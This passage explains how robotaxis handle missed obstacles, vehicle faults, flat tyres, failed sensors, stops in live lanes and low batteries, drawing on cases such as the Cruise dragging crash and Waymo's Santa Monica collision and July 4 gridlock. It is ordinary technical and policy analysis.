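Perception Simplex addresses that failure. Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that the automation had repeatedly failed to register an obstacle. In the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

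The design runs two systems side by side. The main system, Apollo in the tests, does all the normal driving. The second uses an older lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, which uses simple geometry to separate the ground from anything that sticks up from it. The algorithm does not distinguish a pedestrian from a dustbin, because the car should avoid both. It also contains no neural network, so engineers can calculate beforehand how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance.

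The second system compares its own list of obstacles with the main system's. When it finds an obstacle that the main system has missed, it calculates whether that obstacle could get in the car's way before the car could stop. If so, it overrides the main system and brakes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the car will always stop in time for a stationary obstacle that the main system has missed, as long as the obstacle is tall enough and the car keeps below a certain speed. That speed is

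v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. This is the stopping-distance formula solved for v. In their simulation it gave 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph. Working backwards, D comes to only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100. The price of a guarantee is that the car may count only on what the simple algorithm is certain to detect.

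They tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs, with a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. In one set, they deleted the vehicle from the main system's output to imitate a missed obstacle. In another, the car braked from the first instant, which is the best any system could do. Below 17.71 metres per second, the two sets had the same outcomes. Some of those runs must still have ended in collisions, since a car doing 15 metres per second can't stop within 10 metres. Above that speed, the car crashed more often when the main system missed the obstacle than when it braked at once.

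They also ran the algorithm on recordings from 16 clear-weather Waymo scenes, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, it appeared to have missed 163. The researchers inspected these by hand, blamed all of them on oversized labels or on a vehicle detected in two pieces, and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. Having someone else repeat that inspection would be useful.

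The design gives less protection against hitting a pedestrian than against hitting a stalled lorry. The proof covers only stationary obstacles and ones moving away, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road. The second system can only brake, and it can't compare one bad outcome with another. It also steps in only when the main system has missed the obstacle completely, so it doesn't help when the car has detected a pedestrian but predicted their path wrongly.

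Perception Simplex needs the main system to pass on its intermediate results, including its list of objects. An end-to-end model, which computes a trajectory directly from camera images, has no such list to compare, so a checker would have to test the trajectory itself.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She reported minor injuries. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

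These three speeds are not equally well supported. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, also gives the car's speed as 17 mph and cites video showing that it braked, but gives no speed at impact. The crash report that Waymo filed with the road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), lists 6 mph, but that is the company's figure too. The 14 mph comes from Waymo's model.

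The difference between 6 and 14 mph is plausible. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 and about 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. At 17 mph it covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. So the robotaxi would only have had to start braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person.

Whether the car should have been going 17 mph is a separate question. NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. At 15 mph, a car with the same distance to react and brake would have stopped before reaching the girl. At any steady rate of braking, stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 mph, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed, and 15² (225) is less than 17² − 6² (253).

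NHTSA opened an investigation into this issue, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after the collision. It is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. NHTSA initially described the SUV as double-parked. NTSB has since established from video that the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of it. A queue of cars outside a school at half past eight would have been a fairly strong sign to a human driver that children might get out.

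Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't show whether a careful driver would have acted on that hint. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the figure came from the company's earlier model, which Waymo (2026) says focused on when a person would react to a threat. Its successor, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), can also represent a driver who sees trouble coming and slows down beforehand. Such a driver is the more useful comparison for a street outside a school. Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, and NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

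After the impact the car stopped almost at once. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The fast loop braked and a person handled what followed, much as proposed. But driving more slowly outside the school would not have required a quick reaction, and engineers could have programmed the lower speed in advance, as they would a response to a flat tyre.

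### Crash rates

One collision can't show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo's main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Its human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

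A newer Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, extends the record to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and uses 2023 human crash data from the counties where Waymo operates. It accounts for time of day, since human crash rates on city streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. and a taxi fleet may drive a lot at night. It appears to be one of two studies that Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes as peer-reviewed and accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

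The main criticism of these studies is that Waymo supplied the mileage, wrote the crash reports and did the analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide a partial check from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas, excluding motorways. To make the crashes comparable, they read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

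The results fit what a fast loop should do well. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, although this is based on only two crashes. The study shows little about pedestrians because it includes only one Waymo crash involving them, and the margin of error runs from far fewer crashes than human drivers have to well over 50% more. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in a much larger Waymo data set, which covers over 220 million miles to March 2026.

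Even the outside check depends on Waymo's mileage data and the company's own descriptions, and such accounts can conflict with the coded data. Jang found 26 crashes in which the coded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but a language model classified only seven of them that way from the operators' accounts. Injury figures are also hard to compare because about half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury.

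The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it without driving as well as an alert, careful person. Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing stopped school buses, which NHTSA was still investigating in November 2026 (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

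Waymo's figures also don't carry over to other cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. It has the same reaction-time advantage over human drivers as any other computer, so reacting quickly is not enough to make a car safe.

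## Flat tyres and device failures: the procedural layer

The reactive layer, however fast, depends on a working car. A burst tyre changes how the car responds to steering, and a failed lidar removes some of the sensor data that the reactive layer uses. The procedural layer handles such faults with responses written in advance. Writing a sensible response is usually easier than recognising which fault has occurred, and a response that is sensible for one fault can be dangerous if the car has misidentified the problem.

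### From a reading to a response

Handling a failure starts with monitoring. In 2016, Waymo's cars were already running thousands of hardware and software checks every second, according to the company's *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car*. A check may look for data that has stopped arriving, an impossible reading or conflicting readings from two sensors.

Engineers have to decide how many bad readings count as a fault. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second and one in every 1,000 is wrong. If a single bad reading triggered a response, the car would pull over about every 100 seconds. Requiring three bad readings in a row would cut the false alarms to about one in three years of continuous driving, but would delay the response by 0.2 seconds. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, and they often aren't, because something like spray from a lorry can spoil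 a whole run of readings.

The software then has to diagnose the cause, because one symptom can have several. A car may drift to the left because of a burst tyre, a sticking brake or a strong wind from the right. The software compares signals to tell these apart, much as the Procedural Reasoning System did with the space shuttle's jammed gauge. Low pressure in the left front tyre suggests a burst, while normal pressure and an unusually hot wheel suggest a sticking brake.

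The software then grades the fault. In 2016 Waymo described two grades, one for faults small enough for the car to continue, such as low tyre pressure, and one for faults big enough for it to stop or pull over, such as a failed laser. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, later used a finer scale, described in a filing with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). The scale measures how much driving ability the car has left, whichever part has failed.

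| Grade | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Everything, though it needs a service | Continue until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Drive, if necessary within stricter limits | Finish the trip, return to the depot and take no new trips |
| DS3 | Drive well enough to reach the side of the road | Pull over, park, turn on the hazard lights and wait for a crew |
| DS4 | Drive on the backup system only | Slow gradually, steer clear of places such as junctions, then park |
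| DS5 | Brake to a stop, with the main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

Grading failures by what the car can still do saves engineers from listing all the combinations of broken parts, which far outnumber the few things a damaged car can still do. The grade also largely determines the response: continue, continue with limits, pull over or stop in the lane.

A car that pulls over needs a suitable place to stop. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) explains that its cars weigh the safety of riders and other road users, parking law and the effect on traffic, using a detailed map and live data such as open kerb space. The cars use the same method for ordinary drop-offs and for faults, so Waymo gets constant practice at pulling over from its more than 450,000 trips a week. But a car with a fault may lack the working sensors and four good tyres that a car normally has at a drop-off.

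The last step is to call for help. When something interrupts a trip, Waymo's software immediately notifies the company's staff. Waymo advises riders to stay in the car with their seat belts on and contact support.

### A flat tyre

When a tyre bursts, a self-driving car has to correct its steering before it has finished diagnosing the fault. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the burst turns the car 2 degrees off course at 30 metres per second (67 mph), it crosses the lane line in about three-quarters of a second.

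The reactive layer can correct this without any information about the tyre. Its usual lane-keeping corrections just have to be larger. The procedural layer works out why, and then changes what the reactive layer is trying to do. A simplified version of the procedure might look like this:

```
REACTIVE LAYER (runs before, during and after the fault)
    steer back towards the planned path
    keep a safe gap; brake for people and objects

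PROCEDURAL LAYER
    if pressure is low but steady, and steering is normal:
        lower the top speed, finish the trip, book a repair
        keep checking the pressure

    if pressure drops suddenly, or staying in lane takes
    unusual steering:
        limit the reactive layer to gentle braking and wide
        turns, except to avoid a collision
        turn on the hazard lights
        look for a stopping place within easy reach
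        if there is one:  make it the new destination
        if there is none: slow to a stop in the lane,
                          clear of junctions

    once stopped:
        hold the brakes and call for help
        stay put until a person has checked the wheel
```

The procedure is to brake gently, because a flat tyre grips unevenly and hard braking can turn the car further off course. A car braking at 2 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. At ten planning cycles a second, the reactive layer plans about 150 new trajectories in that time.

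The exception for collisions is important but easy to forget. If a pedestrian steps out while the car is limping towards the shoulder, the reactive layer must still be able to brake hard. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which risk takes priority, and at what point.

Low tyre pressure shows why the software has to keep checking a fault after grading it. Waymo's 2016 decision to let a car continue makes sense for a slightly soft tyre, but a slow puncture can start with the same pressure reading and end as a flat tyre.

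### A failed lidar or computer

Engineers build many railway signals to turn red if they lose power. This is called *failing safe*, because the result is harmless when the part stops working. A car on a motorway can't fail safe just by switching off. Slowing from 30 metres per second at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and the car needs steering the whole way. So the car has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps working after a fault for at least long enough to reach a safe stop.

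The usual way to achieve this is redundancy, or having more than one part that can do a job. With a failed lidar, the remaining sensors take over:

```
PROCEDURAL LAYER
    if a lidar sends no data, or disagrees with other sensors:
        if it is unclear which sensor is wrong:
            stop in the lane
        otherwise, ignore the faulty lidar and check what
        the other sensors still cover:
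            every direction:      continue within lower limits,
                                  then return to the depot
            enough to pull over:  pull over
            less than that:       stop in the lane

    once stopped:
        restart the lidar and test it
        call for help if it fails the test

REACTIVE LAYER (meanwhile)
    drive on the remaining sensors, at a speed that lets the
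    car stop within the distance they cover
```

When a car loses a sensor, its highest safe speed can be recalculated from its stopping distance. Suppose the range at which it can reliably detect an obstacle drops from 100 metres to 30. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed falls from about 36 metres per second to 19 (43 mph). That is still fast enough for a city street, so losing one sensor may matter little there and a great deal on a motorway.

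Waymo's sensors overlap partly for this reason. In 2016 the company said its cars could still pull over safely after a glitch in one camera. On the current generation, short-range lidars cover some of the same area as the cameras, according to Waymo (2026).

A failed computer can't run the procedure for its own failure, so another computer has to. In 2016 Waymo's cars had a secondary computer, used only to monitor the main one and, if necessary, pull the car over or stop it. It could take account of hazards such as stopping in the middle of a junction. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the current design, in which two computers normally run full workloads in parallel. If one develops a fault, the other takes over the driving. Waymo doesn't specify whether the car then finishes its trip or pulls over.

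That choice greatly affects the risk. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and the failures are independent. If the car stops within 10 seconds of losing one computer, both will fail before it stops about once in 18 billion hours of driving. If it carries on for half an hour to finish the trip, both will fail before it arrives about once in 100 million hours, which only just meets the target Sifakis gives for safety-critical tasks.

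It matters even more that the two computers fail independently. If just 1% of failures affect both, because of a shared power supply or a software bug, the car loses both about once in a million hours, far more often than the first calculation suggests. Engineers therefore also duplicate the parts around the computer. The backups that Waymo lists include separate braking, steering and power.

Duplicate hardware doesn't help when the software runs as written but responds wrongly to the road. Fox News reports that Waymo issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles after robotaxis drove into closed motorway construction zones. A second computer running the same software would presumably have made the same mistake.

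### Stopping in a live lane

Several of these procedures end with the car stopping in its lane, where another vehicle may run into it. Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether such a stop counts as a success.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes two outcomes. In "park vehicle", the car leaves the driving lane and parks. In "stop-in-path", it makes a controlled stop in its current lane. The consortium prefers parking but accepts a stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition in some circumstances. Its examples include a broken axle, brakes or steering that no longer respond to commands, conflicting readings from redundant sensors, and a flooded road. Traffic can also force such a stop, for example by preventing a car on reserve power from reaching the shoulder before the power runs out.

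The consortium wanted every car to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout a fallback, and to stay still afterwards without power. But it set no test for when a car should give up on parking and stop in the lane, and asked standards writers to develop one.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in an article for Stanford CIS that the problem lies in the term itself. "Minimal risk condition" can mean the best stop that this particular system can manage, which Smith calls the *attainable* condition. It can also mean the stop that people should be able to expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle, if the driving system itself has no limitations. Smith calls this the *expected* condition. Three of Smith's examples show the difference:

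| Event | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

After the collision with the deer, stopping in the lane may well be the best thing to do. Smith still counts it as a failure, because the rest of the car could have reached the shoulder. The designers aren't necessarily to blame, since no machine works perfectly.

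Smith argues that if "minimal risk condition" means whatever stop a system can manage, then any system that can stop always reaches one. But J3016 separates level 4 from level 3 by whether the system can reliably reach that condition without a human. Under that definition, a typical level 3 car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would count as level 4, and level 3 would no longer exist.

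Smith's distinction changes how some of the consortium's cases are classified. The consortium treats a stop caused by contradictory sensors as a minimal risk condition, while Smith would presumably call it a failure of the driving system. The same seems true of the car that runs out of reserve power in traffic, because in Smith's view an inadequate backup supply doesn't lower what people should expect. The distinction's weak point, as Smith admits, is that someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins, and a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

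The dispute affects how robotaxis should be classified. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith applies the distinction to the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and live lanes. Waymo said that its cars sometimes ask staff to confirm that a junction with dark signals is safe to cross, and that a backlog of requests had caused delays. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right classification if a car simply pauses in a live lane while it waits, in a way a human driver would not.

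California's rules define a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition" but don't require the car to leave the lane. Smith also warned that J3016 might replace "minimal" with "mitigated", a change Smith considered unfortunate.

### Checking a procedure

Engineers can check prepared procedures much more thoroughly than learned driving. The flat-tyre procedure above depends on only five facts: whether the pressure is normal, low or falling, whether the steering is normal or unusual, whether there is a stopping place, whether the car is moving, and whether a person has checked the wheel. That makes 48 combinations, few enough to check by hand.

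Engineers can use *model checking* to check large, real-world procedures. They describe the procedure as a set of states, such as "driving", "pulling over" and "waiting for help", with rules for moving between them. They also write down a requirement, for example that after a burst tyre the car never drives off before a person has checked the wheel. A program then explores every sequence of states that the rules allow. It either confirms that the requirement always holds or produces a sequence that breaks it.

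For example, a car might stop because a tyre has burst, and its computer might restart while it waits. The restart would erase the record of the fault, so the car would drive off. An engineer reading the procedure could easily miss this, because each step looks reasonable.

A learned driving model has no comparable list of cases. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms, and engineers can test only a tiny sample of them. Another drawback, according to Waymo (2026), is that an end-to-end model's decisions are hard to trace. The company has added an independent layer to its own system.

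Model checking has limits too. The number of combinations doubles with every extra yes-or-no condition, so 40 conditions give about a trillion. Someone must also write the requirements in a form that a program can check. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered this impossible for written safety standards. The result covers only the procedure as described and assumes that its inputs are correct.

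Engineers test how the complete system responds to faults by deliberately introducing them, a method called *fault injection*. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used it to test two level 4 driving programs, Baidu's Apollo 3.0 and one from Nvidia, in simulated city and motorway driving. They corrupted values inside the software, for instance by making an obstacle disappear or setting the throttle to its maximum.

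They measured safety as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is hazardous if δ is positive without it and falls to zero or below with it.

Several weeks of testing with 5,000 randomly chosen faults produced no hazards. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error usually disappears before it affects the car. About 7% of the random faults made the computer crash or freeze, but Jha and colleagues expected a backup computer to deal with those.

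The researchers then built a statistical model of how errors spread through the software and used it to pick out the most dangerous combinations of fault and moment. Simulating all 98,400 possible faults on their list would have taken 615 days. The model selected 561 in under four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous when the researchers ran them. The hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 moments in the simulated drives.

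In one example, the car was accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle began to move into its lane, which cut δ from 20 metres to 2. An error then raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. The same error might have done no harm a few seconds earlier.

The study tested software from 2019 in simple driving, where the car never changed lanes and nothing followed behind it. The faults were brief computing errors, so the results reveal little about burst tyres or failed lidars. But they show that even many random tests that cause no hazard are weak evidence of safety.

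### The Cruise crash

The best-documented failure of a prepared procedure is the crash, mentioned earlier, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

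Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
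| −0.25 s | The robotaxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Its software registers a fault in how the wheels are turning |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

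Avoiding the initial impact was mainly a job for the reactive layer, and whether it could have done so is debatable even on the investigators' own figures. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely only if it had commanded the brakes the instant she landed. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, noting that the car took half a second to respond and had been tracking her when the Nissan hit her.

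The events after the first stop are much clearer. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. It classified this collision as a side impact, although the car had hit her with its front bumper and run over her. That classification triggered a procedure for pulling over into the outermost lane. According to Exponent, the alternative was an emergency stop. The software's estimate of her position was inaccurate, and Koopman notes that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her.

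Even with that mistake, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The crucial mistake was about where the pedestrian was. The software had classified her only intermittently, but failing to identify her as a pedestrian was not the cause, because its collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. The car pulled over even though those rules assumed that it might have hit someone.

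A fault check ended the dragging. Her trapped body made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. Without the check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The software still hadn't detected the person underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. That morning the car had signalled that a camera needed recalibrating, but technicians had cleaned the sensors and confirmed that the problem was gone. The second computer and backup brakes that protect against a failed device would have made no difference.

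California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) followed on 2 November and covered all 950 units with the software. The company updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses a response, and said a car with the new version would have stayed still in the same situation. The recall report doesn't mention the map error.

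Cruise estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so the company could easily have operated for years without discovering the problem on the road. Fault injection might have found it sooner, if someone had thought to give the software a false report of a side impact while a person lay under the car.

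Model checking would probably not have found the Cruise car's error. Pulling over after a minor side impact and staying put after running someone over are both reasonable rules, so a program that checked them against correct inputs would have found nothing wrong. Fisher and colleagues argue that certifying a machine sometimes requires knowing why it acted as well as what it did, and they give the example of a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit. The Cruise car likewise applied a reasonable rule in the wrong situation because it had misidentified the collision.

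Better recognition would help, but engineers can also write procedures that do less harm when recognition fails. Suppose blocking a lane for a few minutes counts as one unit of harm, and moving with a person under the car counts as 10,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. Just after a collision with something that may have been a person, the car's software can rarely establish that the chance is that low.

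Koopman reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who may be underneath. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to let its cars move by themselves, and recommends a brief wait for remote staff instead. The wait would have been very brief at Cruise, where staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. One later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood. If the car had waited for them, the staff could have kept it where it was.

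## Low battery and faulty lights

A car with a low battery or a dead headlight can usually wait for a human, but waiting is worthwhile only if the human can help. A person might notice the fault, decide what to do, do physical work that the car can't, or have the legal authority to act. The kind of help needed depends on whether the problem is the battery or the headlight.

### How long a car can wait

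A robotaxi uses energy even when it stands still, because its computers and sensors stay on, as does the heating or air conditioning. The time it can wait before it must leave for a charger is

T = (E − E_return)/P

where E is the energy left in the battery, E_return is the energy the car needs to reach the charger, and P is the power it draws while stationary. Suppose it has 9 kWh left, needs 4.5 kWh to reach the charger and draws 3 kW. It can then wait 1.5 hours. These figures are assumptions, but 9 kWh is a tenth of a 90 kWh battery, which is about the size of the one in Waymo's Jaguars.

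Once the 1.5 hours are up, the car no longer has enough energy to reach the charger, although its computers and lights can run for another 1.5 hours. If someone answers its message after two hours, the car will still seem to be working but will need a tow.

Slow traffic can shorten the hour and a half available to answer a message, because it raises E_return. If the charger is 11.25 miles away and the car averages 25 mph, the drive takes 27 minutes and uses 4.5 kWh, of which 3.15 kWh moves the car and 1.35 kWh runs the computers and other equipment. In slower traffic, the equipment runs for longer and uses more energy. The table assumes that moving the car takes the same energy at any speed, which is only roughly true.

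| Average speed to the charger | Energy needed | Time the car can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 4.5 kWh | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 10 mph | 6.5 kWh | 50 minutes |
| 5 mph | 9.9 kWh | None, because it can't get there |

A charge that is enough on a quiet night can therefore be too low in a traffic jam. Setting off earlier helps. At the 15% threshold in Sifakis's example, the same battery would hold 13.5 kWh, so the car could wait over an hour even if traffic then moved at 5 mph.

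A fleet operator can also build the wait into the decision to accept a passenger. The car takes a trip only if

E ≥ E_trip + E_return + P × T_reserve

where E_trip is the energy for the trip, E_return now runs from the passenger's destination, and T_reserve is how long the car should be able to stand in traffic. With 4 kWh for the trip, 4.5 kWh to reach the charger and a two-hour reserve, the car needs 14.5 kWh. Software can apply this rule to thousands of cars without asking anyone. A person still has to choose the two hours, but can do that in an office months beforehand.

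### Charging in 2026

It generally makes sense for fleet software to charge cars when few people want rides and electricity is cheap, and to stagger charging so that cars don't queue. This works only if there are enough chargers. EVgo, an American charging company, had 120 stalls dedicated to driverless car companies earlier in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘They come in droves’* (2026). Uber announced in February that it would spend more than $100 million on fast-charging hubs for driverless cars, according to Tesla Mag's *Recharge des robotaxis*.

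In a new city, a fleet may have to share public chargers with other drivers. Waymo opened its San Diego service in September 2026, and local drivers soon complained that its cars were filling the fast chargers. One driver told the Los Angeles Times about waiting an hour to charge and seeing three Waymos at a station with four spots. Waymo said it tries to keep its cars from bunching up and moves to dedicated charging as its operations in a city mature. Some of the cars at public chargers may have had a human specialist on board who had stopped for a break.

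These complaints make it harder to say who should decide when a car charges. The traveller and the fleet operator have an obvious claim, but perhaps so do other people who need the charger. San Diego's city council voted unanimously in September to ask the state for more control over driverless cars, and to keep charging hubs away from homes and schools. In Santa Monica, the council ordered Waymo's charging provider to stop working overnight because of the noise. People outside the company may therefore want to set some of the rules, though none of this requires a human to decide when an individual car charges.

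Most robotaxis can't plug themselves in. Waymo posts people at some public charging stations to plug in its cars. The robotaxis now on trial in Europe also need someone to connect the cable, according to Tesla Mag.

Two alternatives to plugging in cars by hand are on their way. Rocsys (2026), a Dutch-American company, has built a robotic arm that hangs from an overhead rail, finds the charging socket with cameras and plugs in the cable. One arm can serve up to ten bays. The system was in pilot use in April 2026, with a large rollout planned for 2027. The company reports a success rate of over 99.9%. At 99.9%, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each charge twice a day would have about two failed attempts a day, whereas people now have to plug in a cable 2,000 times. The success rate is the company's own figure, and it may be lower at a busy robotaxi depot than at the sites where Rocsys measured it.

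Tesla wants to remove the charging cable. Its two-seat Cybercab parks over a pad in the ground and charges wirelessly. In February 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, gave Tesla a waiver for the short-range radio that lines the car up with the pad. The waiver covers commercial fleets and paid public stations as well as private garages. The Cybercab had only just started carrying paying passengers in Austin when Tesla Mag described the system, so there is little evidence yet of how well the charging works at scale.

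### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people went to the northern edge of San Francisco on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterwards the roads jammed for hours, especially in the Presidio, a large park with few ways out. Dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many drove away once the traffic cleared. Waymo confirmed to KQED that others had run out of charge while idling and needed a tow, but it would not give numbers (*SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*, 2026).

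The robotaxis were only one cause of the jam. The bridge was closed, far more people came than the city expected, and a director of the city's transport agency told KQED that the system could not handle the volume. Waymo also pointed to unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes an email in which Uber told city supervisors that a few obstructions can disrupt a whole network when there are few ways in and out. By Uber's count, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm, twice as bad as on a busy air-show Saturday the previous October.

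Still, the stopped cars made things worse. A line of stalled Waymos blocked a connecting road in the Presidio. At another spot, robotaxis queued behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) quotes a resident who watched human drivers there slowly realize they had to pass the whole line. It isn't clear whether the disabled car had a flat battery or some other fault.

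Of the four stages of handling a fault, these cars failed at making the car safe, because once traffic had hemmed them in, they could neither reach a charger nor park out of the way. Detection is unlikely to have been the problem, since a car can measure its own charge. One driver told reporters he had been stuck for two hours. Standing for two hours at 3 kW uses 6 kWh, which would take the car in the earlier example from 9 kWh to 3 kWh, too little to reach its charger.

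Giving the decision to a human that night would have achieved very little. If a person had immediately told the car to go and charge, it couldn't have done so. The message might not have reached the car either, because many people in the area lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that Waymo's few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at the same time. Repairs were also harder, because a tow truck has to get through the same traffic.

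Waymo could have helped a great deal that afternoon by deciding to keep cars with less than a quarter of their charge away from the fireworks. The car in the example would need about that much, or 22 kWh, to stand for four hours and then crawl to the charger at 5 mph. The mayor had publicly warned of delays, so a long jam was foreseeable even if some of the road closures were not. Either a planner or a program with a calendar of events could set such a limit for one evening. People tend to be good at this kind of judgement about unusual circumstances, but the decision has to come well before any car reports a low battery.

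Mayor Daniel Lurie afterwards asked California to set standards for driverless cars in extraordinary conditions. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that his letter described cars stuck in travel lanes and public shuttles trapped behind them. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches.

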